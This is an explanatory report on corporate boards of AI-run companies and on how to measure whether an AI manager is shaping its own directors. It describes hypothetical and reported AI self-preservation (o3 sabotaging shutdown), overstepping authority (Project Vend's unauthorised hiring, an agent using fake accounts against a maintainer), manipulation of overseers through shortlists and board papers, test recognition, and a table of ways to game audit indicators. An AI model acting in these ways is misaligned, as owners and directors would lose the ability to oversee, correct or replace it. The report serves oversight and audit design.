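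Arbel and colleagues propose a third form, the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. One or more AI systems would hold a master digital key to spend the company's money and sign its contracts. They could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Each action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace who had authorized it.

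Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share important permissions only with systems whose goals match their own. They see this as an advantage, because the company would then act consistently and respond to the threat of a lawsuit. But it could also mean that no AI system inside the company has a reason to report the manager to the company's human owners.

| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill | A-corp |
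|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | One AI agent | AI agents or robots | AI systems with digital keys |
| Owner | One person or Delaware entity | Human shareholders optional | Identifiable humans |
| Other human role | Representative of the owner | Legal representative and promoter, even in the most autonomous version | None in daily management |
| Status | Not introduced by November 19, 2026 | Before Congress in July 2026 | Academic proposal |

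An AI-run business could also end up with no overseer. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Fagan imagines an automated newsletter whose ownership records disappear. The software could keep selling subscriptions and paying its bills even though nobody would know who was entitled to stop it.

### Deliberate influence and side effects

An AI manager could deliberately try to get friendlier directors, for instance because they would be less likely to replace it. It could also make its board friendlier as a side effect of its training or of a careless instruction.

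Shutdown tests provide some evidence that AI systems can resist being replaced. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. But o3 dates from 2025, and disabling a shutdown mechanism is much simpler than reshaping a board over several years.

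It is also unclear what an AI manager would count as being replaced. If a board replaced it with a copy of the same model, the first system might have no reason to object, provided the copy pursued the same goals. But the board might gain very little, because the copy would probably make similar decisions.

The Delaware draft would partly remove the distinction between deliberate influence and side effects. It presumes that an AI agent intended any consequence of its actions that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. This would help plaintiffs, who could hardly prove what software had intended. An assessor still needs the distinction because the remedies differ. Better instructions may fix a side effect, but a system that is trying to shape its board should have no part in choosing directors.

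### Criteria and shortlists

Suppose a nominating committee asks an AI system to write the criteria for a new director and cut a list of 300 names to ten. A system working toward a friendly board could require "a record of successful work with AI", which sounds sensible but would exclude many skeptics. The committee could then choose freely among the ten without seeing the people it might have preferred.

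The shortlist could also be biased without any such aim, because AI models tend to favor text like their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their résumés with the model that did the screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote theirs themselves. Walter Laurito and colleagues found a similar preference in 2025 when models chose between descriptions of products, movies and research papers.

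If half of the equally qualified candidates had polished their résumés with the screening model, these figures imply that they would get 55% to 62% of shortlist places. That is unfair to the others, but it is a weak way to get a friendly board, because a director who used the model on a résumé will not necessarily be lenient toward it. Xu and colleagues also cut the bias by more than half with simple measures aimed at the model's ability to recognize its own writing.

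AI can also make it harder for people to judge candidates. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright in which generative AI made screening 4–9% less accurate because less-qualified people used it to sound like experts. A committee might respond by relying more on an AI system's assessment, which would increase the system's influence.

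These hiring results may exaggerate the danger for boards. Most new directors come through search firms or people who know them, and a committee usually meets the finalists. The selection criteria probably matter more than how a model reads résumés, because they determine who is considered. If many companies used the same model to write their criteria, their boards might all overlook the same people.

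### What directors read

All company directors depend on management for information, but an AI manager could write far more of it at almost no cost and tailor it to each reader. To protect itself, it might leave a failed project out of the board papers, or send a likely critic 900 pages the night before a meeting. A system with no such aim could do similar harm. If told to keep papers short, it might drop the doubts and minority opinions that directors most needed to see.

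The signed records in the Delaware draft would help only if someone read them. If an AI manager took 10,000 recorded actions in a day and a person spent ten seconds checking each, the review would take almost 28 hours. The owner would probably use another AI system to read the records and report anything unusual.

A second AI system may miss the same things as the first. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots, which made sense because they ran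 on the same model.

A board that checks its AI manager's papers with the same model may gain very little. A model from another developer would be a better choice, though it could still share some weaknesses if its training had been similar.

### Pay, workload and bylaws

Directors of a Delaware corporation normally set their own fees, but someone has to prepare a comparison with fees at other companies. An AI manager given that task could seek the directors' favor by choosing companies that pay their directors unusually well. It could also assign its critics the most tedious committee work. Even without such an aim, a system trained to please directors might drift toward high fees and short agendas. Anthropic suspected that many mistakes by AI agents running a shop came from training them to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

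In Project Vend, a staff member reported that people were stealing from the shop's fridge. Claudius, the AI agent, asked that person to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. It withdrew the offer when another employee objected. Claudius was trying to stop thefts rather than win over an overseer, but a more capable agent with the same freedom could pay the people who check its work.

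Under the Delaware draft, either the AI manager or the company's owner (its "member") could decide to distribute money to the owner before the company dissolves. The company would have to keep enough capital after a distribution, and the owner would have to contribute more if the company ran short. The manager's decisions would therefore affect both what the owner received and what the owner had to contribute, which could make the owner reluctant to interfere with a manager that kept the payments coming.

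An AI system could also influence a board through the company's bylaws. It could draft, in minutes, hundreds of pages as unreadable as AIM ImmunoTech's longest bylaw. A system acting to protect itself might add a high threshold for removing managers, or a rule that only candidates on its own list could stand. But a system without that aim might copy the strictest provisions it had seen at other companies if asked to "reduce the risk of a hostile nomination". Before directors approve a change, they should be able to explain in their own words what it does.

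### Dependence on the system's advice

Directors who rely on an AI system may become worse at judging it. The best evidence comes from other kinds of work. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

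In a randomized trial at Anthropic, published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterward, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Participants who had used the assistant to understand the material did better than those who had let it do the work.

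Neither study involved directors, who meet a few times a year and may have less skill to lose than a doctor who works every day. But new directors have to learn a company's business, and the developers' results suggest they would learn less if the system always gave them a finished answer. They would then find it harder to notice wrong answers. A system trying to stay indispensable could make this more likely by leaving out its reasoning, though one trying only to save directors time might do the same.

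### Ferreira and Li's model of private AI advice

AI advice could change a board even if the chief executive remained human. Ferreira and Li cite a 2026 survey in which top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025 and chief executives used it more often than their colleagues. They model what might happen when a chief executive can privately consult an AI system instead of the board.

In the model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and learns whether he or she can judge it unaided. If not, the chief executive can seek advice from the board or the AI system. The board's advice is better, but asking for it reveals that the chief executive is struggling, and the board may then dismiss him or her.

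Let *w* be the bonus for a successful deal and *B* the personal value of keeping the job. The board's advice works with probability 1 − η and the AI system's with probability κ. The board is tough enough to dismiss a weak chief executive with probability π. The chief executive asks the board for help only if

(1 − η)*w* + (1 − π)*B* ≥ κ*w* + *B*.

The left side is the expected benefit of asking the board, and the right side is the benefit of quietly asking the AI system and keeping the job. The condition simplifies to

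π ≤ (1 − η − κ)*w*/*B*.

In the model, as the AI system gets better, the board has to be less threatening if it wants the chief executive to ask it for help. The owners therefore choose a friendlier board for the company's benefit. The AI system thus makes boards less independent even though nobody is trying to capture them.

Ferreira and Li's diagrams use illustrative values in which the board's advice works 60% of the time. With these values, their formulas give a 50% chance of a tough board without AI. If the AI system's advice works 20% of the time, that chance falls to about 28%, and the chief executive's first bonus falls by a sixth. The lower pay exactly offsets the chief executive's greater job security, but the company loses value because it keeps more weak chief executives.

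AI has a better effect if it makes chief executives more skilled than if it replaces the board's advice. The board still becomes friendlier, and its chance of being tough falls to 23% if AI also expands by half the range of problems that each chief executive can solve. But the greater skill raises the company's value by more than the weaker oversight lowers it. So a less independent board is not always bad for shareholders in this model, much as in Hermalin and Weisbach's.

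Ferreira and Li also consider directors' use of AI, which weakens the effect but reverses it only if AI helps directors considerably more than it helps the chief executive. That seems unlikely when both use similar systems and the chief executive uses them every day.

The model has two important limits when applied to an AI-run organization. It treats the chief executive's work as a "messy job" that humans must do, and its main mechanism is a human's fear of dismissal. Ferreira and Li partly relax the first assumption by letting AI find deals on its own. If AI has a small ability to do this, pay and monitoring both rise, because owners have to stop the chief executive from secretly leaving the work to AI. Once AI's ability passes a certain point, the company stops paying for the chief executive's effort, and pay and monitoring both fall to their minimum. The model therefore fits a company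 that is becoming more automated better than one that AI already runs.

The model's prediction also might not hold at companies with scattered shareholders. Controlling shareholders choose how independent the board is, but at these companies the sitting directors mostly choose the candidates, and they might not adjust the board as the model predicts. The prediction also depends on the advice being private. If directors could see what the chief executive had asked the AI system, the chief executive could no longer hide a weakness by consulting it. The drawback is that some chief executives might then stop using it for difficult problems.

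### What has happened so far

The closest thing to an AI agent choosing its own boss was a mistake in Project Vend. Staff were voting on a name for the AI chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded the AI agent Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with electing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to the AI, Seymour Cash.

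*The Wall Street Journal* tested a version of the same shop in its newsroom. Joanna Stern reported in the paper in December 2025 that a reporter gave the agents forged board minutes suspending the AI chief executive's authority and stopping sales for profit. The agents eventually accepted the minutes and gave the goods away.

In both cases, people manipulated AI agents. This points to a different problem, that an AI manager may not know who its board is. Someone who convincingly imitated the directors might take control of the company without replacing any of them. A board could reduce this risk by giving orders through a secure channel, much as the A-corp proposal requires a digital signature for every action.

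In a July 2026 test, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who could accept or reject the code. The UK AI Security Institute, which describes the test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), had turned off some safeguards, and newer models behaved this way less often. The agent was trying to get its code accepted rather than to choose who would judge it, but fake support could also help a favored board candidate.

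AI agents already choose some of the people who work for them. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna hires employees and sets prices. Hiring a shop assistant gives an agent practice at selecting people, but the assistant, unlike a board, has no power to dismiss the agent. None of these cases shows an AI system choosing its own board.

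### Why the risk may be small

An AI manager lacks much of what gives human executives influence over directors. It has no old friends or club memberships, and it cannot offer a director a seat on another board where it serves. It also has no salary to protect. Its owners can change its instructions or retrain it, and its messages can leave a record, unlike a chief executive's private conversation over lunch.

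Deliberate influence may also come from the people who control the system. A founder could instruct an AI manager to prefer loyal candidates, and the shortlist might look more neutral than one the founder had written. The company that developed the model could affect many boards at once by changing how the model ranks candidates. An assessor should therefore find out who writes the system's instructions and who can change them before treating it as an independent actor.

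The lack of an obvious motive is a good reason to doubt that an AI manager would try to capture its board, at least until there is evidence of one trying to influence its directors. Doubts about whether AI agents are capable of it are weaker. Agents in Project Vend's second phase accepted forged minutes, but they used models from 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

An AI manager could influence the board as a side effect of its work, even if it has no motive to do so. Owners can correct a biased shortlist or a misleading summary only if they notice it, and they may have to rely on the AI manager's own reports to notice it. They may also be unable to run the business without the AI, just as OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff in 2023.

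## Measuring whether an AI-run organization is shaping its board

To find out whether an AI manager is influencing its board, owners need evidence from sources other than the AI manager. Researchers have not published a validated measure of that influence. The indicators below extend evidence about human executives to AI managers, and nobody has tried them on a real AI-run company.

A few published measures come close. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether AI screeners prefer job candidates who trust AI, then simulated how boards of such people would vote. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of what a person loses by relying on an AI adviser, calculated as the value the person could have secured alone minus the value secured with the advice. The index covers one person rather than a board, and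 applying it to a board would require knowing what the directors would have decided unaided. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even within military AI, no formal framework yet clearly defines the gradual loss of human control.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | Data | Baseline | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominees who originated with the AI | Earliest record of every name, including rejected ones | Executives' share at human-run companies, about a fifth or more | The AI searched a larger pool |
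| Directors appointed since the AI took over | Directors' start dates and the date the AI first helped choose directors | Turnover at similar companies over the same period | Retirements and term limits |
| Dissenters' departures | Objections, departures and the reasons for them | Colleagues who considered the same proposals | Dissenters were closer to the end of their terms |
| Falling dissent | Minutes, early drafts, private objections | The same board before the AI took over | Better proposals, or disputes settled before the meeting |
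| Directors' financial dependence | Fees, stock and consulting pay, and directors' other income | The same directors in earlier years, and peers whom an outsider selects | More work, or scarce skills |
| Rule changes | Every version of the bylaws, committee charters and AI permissions | Changes at similar companies in the same years | A new law, or standard legal advice |
| AI-written papers adopted unchanged | Drafts, decisions and directors' earlier views | How often the board adopted human managers' proposals | The AI is usually right |

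**Nominees.** An AI system that scans thousands of biographies will probably be the first to record most names, so a high share of nominations means little by itself. It is more useful to compare how often each source's candidates reach the shortlist. If 12 of the AI manager's 60 candidates reach it, and 3 of the 40 proposed by directors and a search firm do, the success rates are 20% and 7.5%. If the AI manager also drew up the shortlist, someone outside the company should compare the two groups' qualifications without knowing who proposed whom.

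**Appointments since the AI took over.** Co-option is measured from the date a chief executive took office, but an AI-run company may replace its model twice a year. Suppose an AI system took over management in January 2027 and the company switched to newer models in 2028 and 2029. Seven of its ten directors joined after January 2027, but only one joined after the latest switch. Co-option is 0.7 if measured from the takeover and 0.1 if measured from the latest switch. If the measurement restarted with every new model, a company could keep its score near zero by changing models often.

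The assessor should count an AI system's time in influence from the date it first helped to choose directors. That may be earlier than the date it formally took over management, just as Musk had influence at Tesla before he became chief executive. When a new model replaces the old one, the count should restart only if the new model inherits no memory, instructions, candidate files or selection criteria, and few replacements would qualify. The assessor should also record who writes the AI manager's instructions, because the same person may write them for every model.

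The simplest measure of a director's financial dependence is the share of their annual income that comes from the company, including consulting fees and gains on stock. Payments from the AI model's developer should also count, since a director who consults for the developer has a reason not to recommend a competitor's system.

The assessor can sort rule changes by whether they make the AI manager, or directors who favor it, harder to replace. Whoever sorts them should not know who proposed each change. The assessor should also consider when each change was made. Many companies rewrote their nomination bylaws when the universal proxy card was introduced, so a similar change at that time would reveal little about any one company.

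### Dissent and unchanged papers

Boards of human-run companies also rarely disagree with management. *What Do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, examined a year of board minutes from each of nine companies controlled by the Israeli government, according to NBER's summary of the study. The boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time and received a single option for 99% of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took the initiative on 8.1%. Companies with other kinds of owners may differ, so a board's own past is a better baseline where the records exist.

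Because these rates are so low, a board can go a long time without recording disagreement before its silence becomes suspicious. If each issue independently has a 3.3% chance of causing disagreement, a board that considers 50 issues a year has a 19% chance of recording none that year. Over 100 issues, the chance is still about 3%. Requests for information are more common, so a fall in them would be detectable sooner. At the 8% rate, a board would go 50 issues without a request only about 1.5% of the time.

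An assessor who measures only how much of an AI-written paper's wording directors adopt would exaggerate how far they deferred, because directors can keep the wording but reject the paper's judgment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 tickets for which an AI system had drafted security analysts' reports. The analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91% of cases, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%.

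Directors who adopt a recommendation may simply agree with it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore measures reliance only where a person's first decision differed from the AI system's. A board could do the same if directors wrote down a provisional view before opening the board paper. Suppose they initially disagree with 20 of 100 recommendations and end up accepting 18 of those 20. The overall adoption rate is 98%, which could look like agreement, but the directors accepted 90% of the recommendations they first disagreed with.

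Deferring to the AI manager can still be sensible if it has earned the directors' trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on agents' performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Directors may also defer because they mistake well-presented papers for accurate ones, even if the manager isn't trying to influence them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. A board can find out which explanation fits by having an outside reviewer occasionally insert an error into a board paper, with the directors' prior consent, and checking whether anyone catches it before the vote.

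### Testing departures

Suppose four of the ten directors on a board have objected to the AI manager's proposals. Four directors then leave, and three of them are dissenters. If dissent had nothing to do with leaving, every group of four directors would be equally likely to go. There are 210 such groups, of which 24 contain exactly three dissenters and one contains all four. The chance of losing three or more dissenters is therefore

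(24 + 1)/210 = 25/210 ≈ 12%.

This result is too common to prove much about one board. A single board can meet the usual 5% standard only if all four dissenters leave, which has a 1 in 210 chance.

Now suppose the same thing happens on five boards with the same AI manager. Chance predicts that 4 × 4/10 = 1.6 dissenters will leave each board, or 8 in total, but 15 have left. The variance for one board is

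4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (10 − 4)/(10 − 1) = 0.64,

so the standard deviation for all five is √(5 × 0.64) ≈ 1.79. The observed total is (15 − 8)/1.79 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations above what chance predicts. Counting every combination exactly, the probability of 15 or more is about 1 in 9,300.

The assessor must choose the five boards before finding out who left. Among 100 boards of this kind where dissent makes no difference, about 12 would lose three or more dissenters by chance, and anyone who picked five of those 12 would get the same result. The calculation also assumes that dissenters were otherwise no more likely to leave than their colleagues. If some directors had reached a term limit, the assessor should exclude them, as on a human-run board. Even then, a strong result would show only that dissent and departure were correlated, since some dissenters may have resigned to protect themselves from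 liability.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1% of boards are captured, meaning that management has enough influence over the directors to escape real oversight. A screen flags 90% of the captured boards and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 boards, 100 are captured, and the screen flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged boards, or about 15%, are captured.

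A second screen of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first screen's. About 81 captured boards and 25 sound ones would fail both, so about 77% of the boards that failed both would be captured. But most of the seven indicators are not independent. A wave of retirements raises the share of new directors, removes some dissenters and reduces dissent all at once. An assessor learns more by combining data on departures with an experiment on how the AI manager treats candidates, because retirements can't affect the experiment.

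These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows how many AI-run organizations will shape their boards or how often any of these indicators will be wrong. If 10% of boards were captured, a single alarm would be right two-thirds of the time.

### Rerunning a shortlist

A company can restore an AI manager to an earlier state and run it again with one detail changed, which can show whether it avoids directors who might oppose it. A human chief executive can't repeat a choice this way, because they would remember the first one. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses this approach to look for demographic bias. It changes one signal in one résumé, puts the résumé back in the pool and scores it again, while the other candidates' scores stay fixed.

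1. Restore the AI manager to its state just before a real search, with the same instructions, criteria and files.
2. Write two versions of one candidate's biography. One records that the candidate voted against a chief executive's acquisition plan at another company, and the other that the candidate reviewed the plan. Keep everything else the same, including the length.
3. Run the shortlist with each version, leaving the other candidates unchanged and varying the order in which they appear.
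4. Repeat with other candidates, and count how often only one of the two versions makes the list.

Suppose the assessor tests 200 candidates. In 160 cases both versions make the list or neither does, which reveals no preference. In 30 cases only the version without the opposing vote makes it, and in 10 only the version with the vote does. If the vote made no difference, a split at least this lopsided against the version with the vote would occur in about one in 900 such experiments. The experiment can therefore provide strong evidence about a single company, while departures almost never can.

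Mao and colleagues ran the nearest published equivalent. They had an AI model write four versions of the introduction to each of 566 real résumés: trusting AI, neutral about it, not mentioning it, or knowledgeable but skeptical and insistent on human oversight. Seven AI models then chose between versions of the same résumé. All seven preferred each of the other three versions to the skeptical one. Against the skeptical version, the neutral version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 16 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model.

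The gap shrank to between 3 and 17 points when the two résumés belonged to different people, because differences in qualifications usually mattered more. An AI manager with this bias would therefore decide close calls against skeptics rather than exclude all of them, but finalists for a board seat are often closely matched. Directors are also supposed to question management, so penalizing candidates for their willingness to do so would be harder to excuse in a board search than in most hiring.

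The same study simulated boards of five directors who voted on 154 proposals, some of which had a fatal flaw. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for skeptical boards, while both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive authority to AI. But one AI model played all the directors, and the researchers had told it what each should think of AI, so part of the gap reflects those instructions, and the results do not estimate how human directors would vote.

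### Making the experiment realistic

Simple tests can miss a bias that appears in normal use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested AI models on paired résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. The models showed little bias until they were also given details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates, even though the models had been told to avoid bias. An assessor should therefore test with the company's actual instructions and a real pool of candidates.

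An instruction to be fair is weak evidence that the results are fair, and it can make bias worse. When Mao and colleagues told one model to ignore attitudes toward AI unless they showed relevant competence, its net preference for the neutral version over the skeptical one rose from 79 to 92 points.

Asking the AI manager about its preferences would not work well either. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), language models claimed to trust human experts more than algorithms, but when they had to rely on one or the other, they generally chose the algorithm even if its record was worse.

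*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. If the assessor writes one version of the biography and the AI manager writes the other, the experiment may measure that preference instead. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by having one model write every version.

A company should also repeat the experiment whenever it replaces the model, because the old result may not apply to the new model. In Mao's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favored the version that trusted AI over the neutral one, while the later Gemini 3 Flash clearly favored the neutral one. Each repeat can be large because software does the screening. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name.

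### Comparing models and reading their logs

The assessor can also give the same candidates and criteria to models from several developers. If only the company's AI manager drops candidates with a record of opposing management, its instructions or memory may be responsible, and the assessor can test this by removing them one at a time. If every model drops those candidates, the AI manager may still be biased, because models can share a bias. In Mao's study, all seven models, which came from four developers, rated skeptics lower.

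The AI auditor and the AI manager should work separately. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models were more likely to conform to a majority from their own group, and that the effect was strongest when the group consisted of other AIs. An AI auditor that sees the AI manager's answer first may therefore agree with it too readily.

Logs can show when a candidate's name first appeared, who changed the selection criteria, and which risks were in the working files but not in the board paper. With a human executive, establishing these facts usually depends on the executive's memory. The signed record in the Delaware draft would make them easier to check.

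The reasons for a decision are harder to recover. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, and that some Anthropic models left it out by default. Even the full reasoning might not reveal why a model made a choice. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased choices. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents working from the same data reached conclusions that closely followed their prior beliefs, and that neither the task nor the decision record revealed those beliefs. An AI manager's treatment of two nearly identical candidates is better evidence than its explanation.

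### When the model recognizes a test

An AI manager that recognizes the experiment might treat both candidates fairly only during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' scores for how reliably they rated tests as more test-like than real conversations ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three leading developers scored highest in its family. Companies now use newer models, which are probably even better at recognizing tests.

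Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether recognizing one changes their behavior. Evidence on the second question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behavior. It also cites a study in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats test awareness as a blind spot that its method can measure but not remove.

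*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

Models are also becoming harder to monitor in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for reading a model's reasoning to be a reliable check, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. An assessor should ask for these indicators before relying on an AI manager's written reasoning.

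For these reasons, a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI agent that had attacked a real software project during a test. The agent often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real. So if an AI manager penalizes a critic in an experiment, the company can't dismiss the result just because the critic was fictional.

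An assessor who finds no penalty should make only a limited claim. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit protocol that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For a board search, the claim might be that 200 runs showed no penalty, but the model may have recognized them as tests.

An experiment is hardest for the AI manager to detect when it is part of a real search. An outsider could add a fictional candidate to the pool, vary that person's record at random from one search to the next, and remove the name before the nominating committee sees the shortlist. Real candidates' biographies would stay accurate. But a company makes only a few board searches a year, so collecting enough results would take a long time unless several companies with the same AI manager pooled theirs.

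### Who should hold the data

The public can't see most of this evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists outside signs that an institution is losing control of its AI, such as changes in safety staffing or a shift from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven" in its public language. But it concludes that some of the most diagnostic signs, such as whether a system's role has grown beyond its original limits, are visible only from inside the institution.

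The AI manager therefore should not hold the only copy of its own logs. An outside custodian, such as an audit firm, should receive a copy of each entry as it is made, along with draft board papers, objections and successive versions of the bylaws. The custodian should also interview departing directors itself. The shareholders should choose the custodian, because a board should not select its own examiner. Where a board picks its own successors, an outside body should make the choice instead. The model's developer may have to supply the raw reasoning, but it should not be the custodian, since it has a commercial interest in a favorable result.

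Directors may speak less freely if they know every draft and objection goes into an archive. The custodian can reduce this problem by publishing only totals and keeping individual records sealed unless a review requires them.

The custodian of the data also needs the power to act on it and a reason to do so. Rosenbacke (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that control requires someone who can notice that things are going badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo what it did, and who would face consequences for staying passive. A custodian that can only read logs meets just the first of these conditions. It should also be able to order a review without the board's permission and report the result to the owners, and it should face a penalty if it ignores a warning. Someone other than the AI manager must be able to suspend the system during the review.

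### What should trigger a review

Some events are serious enough to justify an outside review on their own:

- Logs are missing, or someone has altered them.
- The AI manager has paid or offered something to a director without approval.
- A rule change makes the AI manager harder to replace, and the directors can't explain why they approved it.
- An experiment finds a penalty for candidates with a record of opposing management, and a second experiment with new candidates finds it again.

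The custodian should set thresholds for the statistical indicators in advance and order a review when two indicators that use unrelated data cross them. A single alarm can also be enough if a review is cheap. Suppose a review costs $200,000 and would prevent a $10 million loss if the board proved to be captured. The review pays for itself whenever the chance of capture exceeds 2%, and an alarm that is right 15% of the time is well above that. But a 15% chance of capture is a poor reason to dismiss directors or shut down the AI manager, so an alarm should lead only to an investigation. The custodian should also order a few reviews at random, because an organization that knows the triggers can learn to avoid them.

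### How an organization could game the measures

| Measure | How to improve the score | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Nominees from the AI | Mention a name to a director or search firm, who then proposes it | Search all messages for the earliest mention |
| Appointments since the AI took over | Replace the model to restart the clock | Keep the original date |
| Dissenters' departures | Keep critics on the board but off important committees | Track committee posts as well as seats |
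| Falling dissent | Encourage objections to trivial matters | Count objections to pay, strategy and the AI manager separately |
| Financial dependence | Pay a director's firm or favorite charity | Include payments to connected organizations |
| Rule changes | Change software permissions or informal practice instead of the bylaws | Record those changes too |
| Unchanged papers | Leave small mistakes for directors to correct | Count changes to recommendations, not wording |
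| Paired candidates | Penalize traits that go with independence, such as a career as a regulator | Vary several traits, and change them often |

An AI manager can distort these indicators without planning to deceive anyone. If the company rewards it for a healthy rate of dissent, it may learn that directors readily argue about minor matters such as the office lease, and start putting them on every agenda. The company should never make these indicators part of the AI manager's goals or training, and the custodian should keep the exact thresholds and the timing of experiments out of any system the AI manager can read.
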